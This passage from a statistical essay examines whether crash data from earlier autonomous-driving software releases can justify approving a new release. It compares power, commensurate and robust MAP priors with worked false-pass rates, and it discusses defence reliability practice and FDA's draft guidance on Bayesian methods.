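No published study appears to apply a power, commensurate or MAP prior to crash counts from successive driving releases. The closest work, by safety engineers, uses other methods. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* fits software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over. These models track the trend in failures as developers update the software. They don't need separate mileage for each version, but they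 don't determine how much weight to give miles from an older version when estimating a new version's crash rate.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* carries evidence from one version to the next in calculated examples. In one, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 80% confident that version B is safer. A's record helps so little that starting from scratch may be just as reasonable. At 99% confidence, B needs no test driving if A's mileage falls within a certain range. In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues study the same problem for software in general, where the new system is thought to be better than the old one.

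### Reliability tests after a design change

Engineers have used similar discounts outside driving. *Estimating the failure rate of evolving software systems* (2000) builds a prior for a new software release from the previous release's failures in customer use and a description of how the two releases differ, then updates it with load tests of the new release. The paper illustrates the method with data from a commercial product. The method is close to a discount based on measured differences, and it was published in the same year as Ibrahim and Chen's power prior.

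*A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations* (Griffiths and Thompson, 2014) describes how US Army evaluators handled a similar question about a missile whose only change was an upgraded payload. The old missile had succeeded in 116 of 124 trials. The evaluators kept the most likely success rate at 93.5% but increased the variance about tenfold, because nobody had tested the new payload. Their prior is the same as a power prior that starts from a uniform prior and gives the old trials a weight of about 0.13.

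The new missile then succeeded in 37 of 38 developmental trials. Starting from a uniform prior, the choice of weight changes the result as follows:

| Weight on the old trials | Estimated success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 3.4 points |
| 0.13 | 94.6% | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 93.9% | 1.9 points |

The old and new trials agreed, so the weight hardly affected the estimate. The practical benefit was in the final test, where the evaluators' prior allowed one failure, whereas a conventional test would have required 20 firings without a failure. But the weight was a judgement, and Griffiths and Thompson give no rule for deriving it from the size of the design change. They leave guidelines against using data from systems that are too dissimilar to future work.

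The same evaluators wanted to use failure counts from laboratory chambers to predict field failures of a device that counters roadside bombs. They centred the prior on a mean time between failures 10% shorter than the laboratory result, because the Army typically plans for a drop of that size. A driving regulator could similarly centre a commensurate prior on a crash rate slightly above A's, so that the operator would have to show with its own data that B is no worse.

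These examples are unusual even in defence. *Improving Reliability Estimates*, from the US defence research institute IDA, reports that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon system's reliability uses only data from the last test phase, although three National Academies reports had recommended using data from every phase. Weapons testers usually give old evidence a weight of 0, whereas Waymo counts it in full in its public totals, which is a weight of 1.

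More recent defence research uses power priors directly. In *Bayesian Methods in Operational Testing*, Sieck (2021) builds them from developmental tests to shorten the final tests with real users. In *Flexible, efficient borrowing*, Sieck and Christensen propose a version that accounts for differences between the earlier and current data. Their evidence that it lets testers stop early comes from simulations. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) use real test data from the Army's Stryker vehicles to compare several ways of combining test phases. They measure how each assumption affects the estimated reliability and stress that analysts must be able to justify those assumptions.

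### The data a sound test would need

Testing these methods on driving releases would require miles and crashes for each release, split by city and severity. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so without the split by city, a release that drove mostly in Los Angeles would look worse than it was. The split by severity is needed because the same spread between releases implies very different discount weights for common and rare crashes. Most of this information is already public for Waymo.

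| What the test needs | What is public for Waymo |
|---|---|
| Crashes by city and severity | Yes |
| Miles by city | Yes, as running totals |
| Crashes by release | Only under coarse version labels |
| Miles by release and city | No |
| Dates when each release was on the road | No |

Waymo almost certainly has the missing figures, since it says it monitors its mileage constantly. It could publish them without revealing anything about the software by giving each release an arbitrary code, because an analyst only needs to know which miles and crashes belong to the same release. The hub already lists every crash with its federal report number, so the code would add one column to that file and one to the mileage file.

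The operator would also need to publish these figures for many releases. At its recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes under each monthly release. The earlier example had 27 per release, and distinguishing a spread of 0.15 from zero still took about 150 pairs of releases. Counting every reported crash would give about 94 per release and reduce the requirement to a few dozen pairs, or a few years of data. However, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. The spread for such minor contacts may differ from the spread for injury crashes, so an analyst would have to compare the two before using a spread estimated from all reported crashes in a safety decision.

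Operators could make each comparison more informative by running the old and new releases in the same city at the same time, for example during a gradual rollout. Both releases would then face the same traffic and weather, and the overlapping miles would serve the same purpose as concurrent controls in a platform trial.

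## How often would borrowing pass a release that is less safe?

Nobody can measure how often borrowing misleads a regulator about a real fleet until operators publish miles by release, but we can calculate it for a hypothetical one. Suppose a regulator passes release B if there is a more than 95% posterior probability that its injury crash rate is below 1.0 per million miles. B's true rate is exactly 1.0, so any pass is a false pass. B drives 10 million miles, and the regulator borrows from release A's record of 80 crashes in 100 million miles. A's rate of 0.80 is within the limit, and B's true rate is 25% higher.

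### Counting the false passes

With the same vague prior as before, worth half a crash and no miles, the posterior after B has had $x$ crashes is

$$\lambda \mid x \sim \text{Gamma}(0.5 + 80a_0 + x,\ \ 100a_0 + 10)$$

Without borrowing, B passes with at most five crashes, which put 95.5% of the posterior below 1.0. A sixth crash lowers that to 90.5%. A release with a true rate of 1.0 averages 10 crashes in 10 million miles, so under the Poisson formula it has a 6.7% chance of having five or fewer and passing.

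With $a_0 = 0.5$, B passes with seven crashes (95.8%) but not with eight (94.3%). A release at the limit has seven or fewer crashes 22% of the time, so the false-pass rate is 22%. With $a_0 = 1$, B passes with up to 13 crashes, and the false-pass rate rises to 86%. A's undiscounted record alone gives a 98% probability that the rate is below 1.0, so B would pass without any driving of its own.

The table adds a robust MAP prior and two commensurate priors. The MAP prior is the earlier one built from releases A1 to A3, which have the same 80 crashes in total. It has a starting weight of 0.5 and a vague part that carries as much information as one crash.

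| Prior | Most crashes B may have | Pass rate if B's true rate is 1.0 (false passes) | Pass rate if B is as safe as A (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power prior, $a_0 = 0$ | 5 | 7% | 19% |
| Power prior, $a_0 = 0.1$ | 4 | 3% | 10% |
| Power prior, $a_0 = 0.3$ | 5 | 7% | 19% |
| Power prior, $a_0 = 0.5$ | 7 | 22% | 45% |
| Power prior, $a_0 = 1$ | 13 | 86% | 97% |
| Commensurate prior, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 5 | 7% | 19% |
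| Commensurate prior, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 7 | 22% | 45% |
| Robust MAP prior | 6 | 13% | 31% |

Borrowing a tenth of A's record makes the test slightly stricter. Five crashes in 10 million miles is a lower rate than A's, so borrowing raises the estimate, and the extra miles don't yet narrow the interval enough to offset the increase.

The robust MAP prior is meant to put less weight on old data when they conflict with new data, but it still nearly doubles the false-pass rate. B's most likely counts are 9 and 10 crashes. If B has 10, the weight on the earlier releases rises from 50% to 73%, because 10 is close to the 8 expected from their record. A prior that adapts to the data protects well against a doubled crash rate, but 10 million miles are too few to reveal a 25% increase.

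The false-pass rate falls slowly as B drives more miles. At 100 million miles, it would still be about 17% with $a_0 = 0.5$ and 41% with $a_0 = 1$.

### Why borrowing can't beat a simple crash limit

In the table, every prior that passes more safe releases also passes more unsafe ones. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proved that this is unavoidable for a wide class of tests, including one-sided tests of a Poisson rate. If a regulator strictly limits the false-positive rate, no method of borrowing can increase power, even one that borrows less when the data conflict.

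A's record is already fixed when B starts driving, so any prior the analyst uses produces a list of crash counts for which B passes. If the count is Poisson, no list with the same false-pass rate passes safe releases more often than "at most $k$ crashes". An analyst could choose the same $k$ without using A's record.

Using $a_0 = 0.5$ is therefore equivalent to ignoring A and allowing B up to seven crashes. With seven crashes, B's own data would give only an 83% probability of meeting the limit, instead of 95%. With $a_0 = 1$, the equivalent standard is 17%, which few regulators would accept if an operator proposed it openly. If the regulator insists on a false-pass rate of at most 5%, B can have at most four crashes, with or without A's data. An analyst using $a_0 = 0.5$ would apply that maximum by raising the required probability from 95% to 98%.

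Kopp-Schneider and colleagues consider a case that drug regulators often face, in which a small trial in children borrows data from adults. The trial treats 40 children, and the drug is of no interest if only 20% respond. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. Without borrowing, at least 13 children must respond for the trial to succeed. A power prior with $a_0 = 0.5$, a robust mixture prior and a hierarchical model each lower that threshold to 12, and an empirical Bayes power prior lowers it to 11. The table adds the resulting error rates and power, calculated with the binomial formula.

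| Responders needed | False positives if 20% respond | Power if 30% respond, as in adults |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (no borrowing) | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 | 16% | 69% |

Raising the required probability until the error is below 5% again moves the cut-off back to 13 and removes the extra power. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also tried a deliberately extreme rule that borrows only when the children's response rate exactly equals the adults'. After a correction for false positives, that rule approved the drug with 12 responders but rejected it with 13.

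*Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) recommends setting the test without borrowing to the same false-positive rate as the test with borrowing, so that the comparison is fair. By that standard, borrowing A's record does not improve B's test. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) treats this result as well known for historical data and raises the question of what scientific reason could justify the extra false positives.

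### Should the standard be an average?

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would give up strict error control rather than stop borrowing. A release or a drug has only one true rate, and if the old data are a good guide to it, borrowing makes the final decision more likely to be right. In *Beyond the classical type I error*, Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that the classical error rate is the wrong measure for designs with informative priors, and they propose averaging the error over plausible true values.

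Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, define two such measures. Both need a design prior, a distribution of the true rates that new releases might have. (The analysis prior, by contrast, is the one that produces the verdict.) The Bayesian type I error is the average pass rate among releases that are truly too dangerous. The probability of an incorrect decision is the share of *passing* releases that are too dangerous. If $\gamma$ is the share of all releases that exceed the limit, $\alpha_B$ their average pass rate and $\beta_C$ the average pass rate of the others, then

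$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\gamma\,\alpha_B}{\gamma\,\alpha_B + (1-\gamma)\,\beta_C}$$

To apply this to B, suppose new releases vary around A's rate with a between-release spread of 0.2, on top of the uncertainty about A's own rate. Of 1,000 such releases, about 165 would exceed 1.0 crashes per million miles. With $a_0 = 0.5$, about 22 of those would pass, along with 432 safe ones, so 5% of the passing releases would be unsafe. The last row of the table uses a more pessimistic design prior, with the same variation but centred on the 1.0 limit instead of 0.80.

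| Measure | No borrowing | $a_0 = 0.5$ | $a_0 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate at exactly 1.0 | 7% | 22% | 86% |
| Average false-pass rate, releases centred on A's rate | 4% | 14% | 74% |
| Share of passing releases that are unsafe, centred on A's rate | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Share of passing releases that are unsafe, centred on the limit | 14% | 21% | 41% |

Whether $a_0 = 0.5$ is reasonable depends heavily on the design prior. Judged by the third row, it looks reasonable, because it more than doubles the number of safe releases that pass while 95% of passes remain correct. But if developers' releases tended to be worse than A, as in the fourth row, one pass in five would be wrong.

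FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods also doesn't recommend using the rise in false positives to measure how much an analysis borrows, for two reasons. First, borrowing assumes that the old data are relevant, so judging it by a case in which the drug has no effect is inconsistent with the prior. Second, dynamic methods borrow less when the new results are close to no effect, which limits the rise in false positives.

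Neither reason is very reassuring for a driving release. A safety regulator has to guard against a release that is worse than A, even though A's record makes one unlikely. The robust MAP prior also borrowed more, not less, after B had the 10 crashes expected at the limit.

Some statisticians object to tying Bayesian decisions to classical error rates. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports Frank Harrell's argument that this creates confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that the treatment works given the data. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) seeks a compromise that keeps the informative prior but changes the threshold for success according to how far the old and new data disagree. The analyst can then see in advance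 how many extra false positives each level of disagreement allows.

An average makes more sense for a fleet than for a single drug trial, because an operator may submit a dozen releases a year. But the design prior would have to describe future releases, and a lenient test might encourage developers to submit worse releases. A regulator could reasonably ask for the whole table, including the false-pass rate at the limit, which doesn't depend on the design prior.

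### What FDA's draft guidance asks for

The guidance appears to be still a draft. FDA (2026) announced it on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 March, before starting work on the final version. *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"* (2026) still cited it as a draft in October 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations for drug companies, not legal requirements, and it won't apply to cars. It is still a useful model because FDA has had to decide when old data can support a safety or effectiveness claim.

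| What the draft asks a drug company to do | What this would mean for a driving release |
|---|---|
| Justify the prior, including any evidence against it and any source left out | Explain why A's miles are relevant to B, and list every earlier release excluded, with reasons |
| Fix the prior, the discount and the criterion for success in the protocol | Publish $a_0$ or $\sigma$, the crash-rate limit and the required probability before B carries the public |
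| Simulate how the design performs, including when old and new data conflict | Report B's chance of passing at true rates from well below A's to at least double A's |
| State how much the prior contributes, for example in numbers of patients | Report the borrowed crash count beside the number of crashes expected for B |
| Repeat the analysis with more and less borrowing | Show the verdict for every $a_0$ from 0 to 1 |

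FDA wants simulated error rates because most trial designs are too complicated for a formula. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which is to draw a true value, generate trial data from it, analyse the data with the planned prior, record whether the trial succeeds, and repeat these steps, typically 10,000 or 100,000 times. The false-pass rates above could be calculated directly because B's data were a single Poisson count. An operator whose model included road type, weather and time of day would need to simulate them.

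The draft doesn't fix the required probability but describes several ways to set it. A company can set it to keep the false positive rate at a conventional level, usually 2.5%. If FDA agrees, a company that borrows can instead interpret the posterior directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means accepting a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* reports that most successful Bayesian submissions so far have controlled the classical error rate.

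FDA also allows a company to weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be. For B, a 95% requirement is the right threshold if passing an unsafe release is 19 times as bad as failing a safe one. A regulator might well choose a higher ratio for deaths than for minor injuries.

The draft's example of borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug is Rebyota, which prevents a gut infection from recurring. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from a phase 2 trial, and FDA approved it in 2022. This is closer to the driving problem than borrowing control patients is, but both trials tested the same product, whereas B's software differs from A's.

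FDA says that undiscounted adult data would often meet the usual success criteria for a children's drug before any child had taken part. It considers such a prior inconsistent with the uncertainty about children. Fully pooling A and B has the same fault, since it would pass B before B had driven any miles.

### The tipping-point check

Reporting the verdict for every $a_0$ also shows the smallest weight that changes it. If B has had 8 crashes, it fails the limit of 1.0 without borrowing and passes once $a_0$ reaches about 0.55. That weight corresponds to a between-release spread $\sigma$ of about 0.10 under the earlier formula, $a_0 = 1/(1 + 80\sigma^2)$. Approving B therefore depends on the claim that crash rates typically change by no more than about 10% from one release to the next.

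| B's crashes in 10 million miles | Smallest $a_0$ at which B passes | Largest spread $\sigma$ that allows a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 13 | 1.00 | almost 0 |
| 16 | none | none |

With 16 crashes, B fails at every weight, so the choice of discount does not change the result. With 10 crashes, B's own record is exactly at the limit, and B would pass only if the spread were 0.07 or less. The three example releases, A1 to A3, do not provide enough data to establish the spread that precisely.

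The analyst should check the whole range of weights, not just the two ends. With 5 crashes, B passes at $a_0 = 0$, fails between about 0.03 and 0.12, and passes again from 0.13 upwards. The probability stays close to 95% throughout that range, so B is borderline.

A tipping point doesn't show which weight is right, and it can be misused to choose one after the data are in. An operator that committed to $a_0 = 0.5$ and then saw 8 crashes would narrowly fail, and might then argue for 0.55 in order to pass. The tipping point should be used only to test a verdict reached with a weight fixed in advance.

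### Assuming only that B is probably no worse

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A, and uses no discount weight. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies it to deaths, setting the limit, $p$, at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The paper also assumes that, before any road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that A is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

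Let $\theta$ be that 90% confidence in A and $\varphi$ the confidence that B is no worse than A. If A has driven $n_A$ miles and B $n_B$ miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence that B meets the limit is, leaving out a factor very close to 1 at these mileages,

$$\frac{\varphi + \theta - 1}{(\varphi + \theta - 1) + (1-\theta)\,e^{-p(n_A + n_B)} + (1-\varphi)\,e^{-p\,n_B}}$$

The term with $1-\theta$ covers the possibility that both releases are about as deadly as human drivers, and this term shrinks as either release drives more clean miles. The term with $1-\varphi$ covers the possibility that A is nearly perfect while B is about as deadly as human drivers, which A's clean miles can't rule out.

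Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor wants 95% confidence in B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's miles are enough. If the assessor is only 99% certain, B needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. At 80% certainty, it needs about 170 million.

That last figure is higher than the 69 million miles B would need if the assessor ignored A and held the same 90% belief about B itself. The paper notes that this comparison is slightly unfair, because the calculation with two releases includes no such direct belief about B. Without strong beliefs about either release, starting afresh takes Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

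Since B passes if it completes the required distance without a death, we can also calculate a false-pass rate for each rule. The last column gives the chance that a release exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass.

| What the assessor assumes | Death-free miles B needs | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about A or B (classical test) | 275 million | 5% |
| Power prior with $a_0 = 0.3$ on A's 69 million miles | 254 million | 6% |
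| 80% sure that B is no worse than A | about 170 million | 16% |
| Ignores A, but 90% sure that B is a hundred times safer than humans | 69 million | 47% |
| 99% sure that B is no worse than A | about 19 million | 81% |
| Certain that B is no worse than A | 0 | 100% |

The method is conservative only about the beliefs that the assessor leaves unstated. It accepts the stated beliefs as given, and the result depends mostly on them. If the assessor were only 10% sure that a release met the hundredfold goal, a single release would need 476 million death-free miles instead of 69 million. Old miles could replace *all* of B's driving only if the assessor were about 96% sure that B is no worse than A, however many miles A had driven.

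The seasonal example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in which 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones, has a less extreme starting point. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that its failure rate in spring and summer is at most 1 in 1,000. The 90% confidence that spring and summer are no worse is based on weather and traffic data, in which difficult scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%.

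Each old scenario in effect counts for 0.12 of a new one, and the benefit levels off as the old record grows. With 200 new scenarios, the guaranteed confidence rises from 84.4% with no old ones to 89.9% with 1,000. The paper leaves software updates to future work. They are a harder case because a developer can't look up how often new code will fail, as they could look up how often it rains.

### What each approach has to assume

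| Approach | What someone must justify | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | That B's rate stays constant while it is tested | Most safe releases fail for lack of miles |
| Power prior | The weight $a_0$ | A large old record hides a moderate rise in the crash rate |
| Commensurate prior | The spread $\sigma$, and that B is as likely to be better as worse | Too small a spread has the same effect as too large a weight |
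| Robust MAP prior | That B resembles a typical earlier release, the starting weight and the vague part | It may not react to a rise of 25% |
| Average error | The range of true crash rates among future releases | Developers submit worse releases than expected |
| Worst case | The confidence that A meets its goal and that B is no worse | An overconfident assessor passes B with few or no miles |

The worst-case method can't replace the others for injury crashes, because its result for two releases applies only when neither record contains a failure, and A has had 80. It suits deaths and other very rare events, where an operator can't reliably estimate a discount weight from the crash record.

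Even then, someone has to support the claim that B is no worse than A, for example by comparing the two releases on the same sensor data. Raising the confidence from 80% to 99% cuts the death-free driving required from about 170 million miles to 19 million. It's hard to see how an assessor could show that a new driving system deserves 99% rather than 95%.
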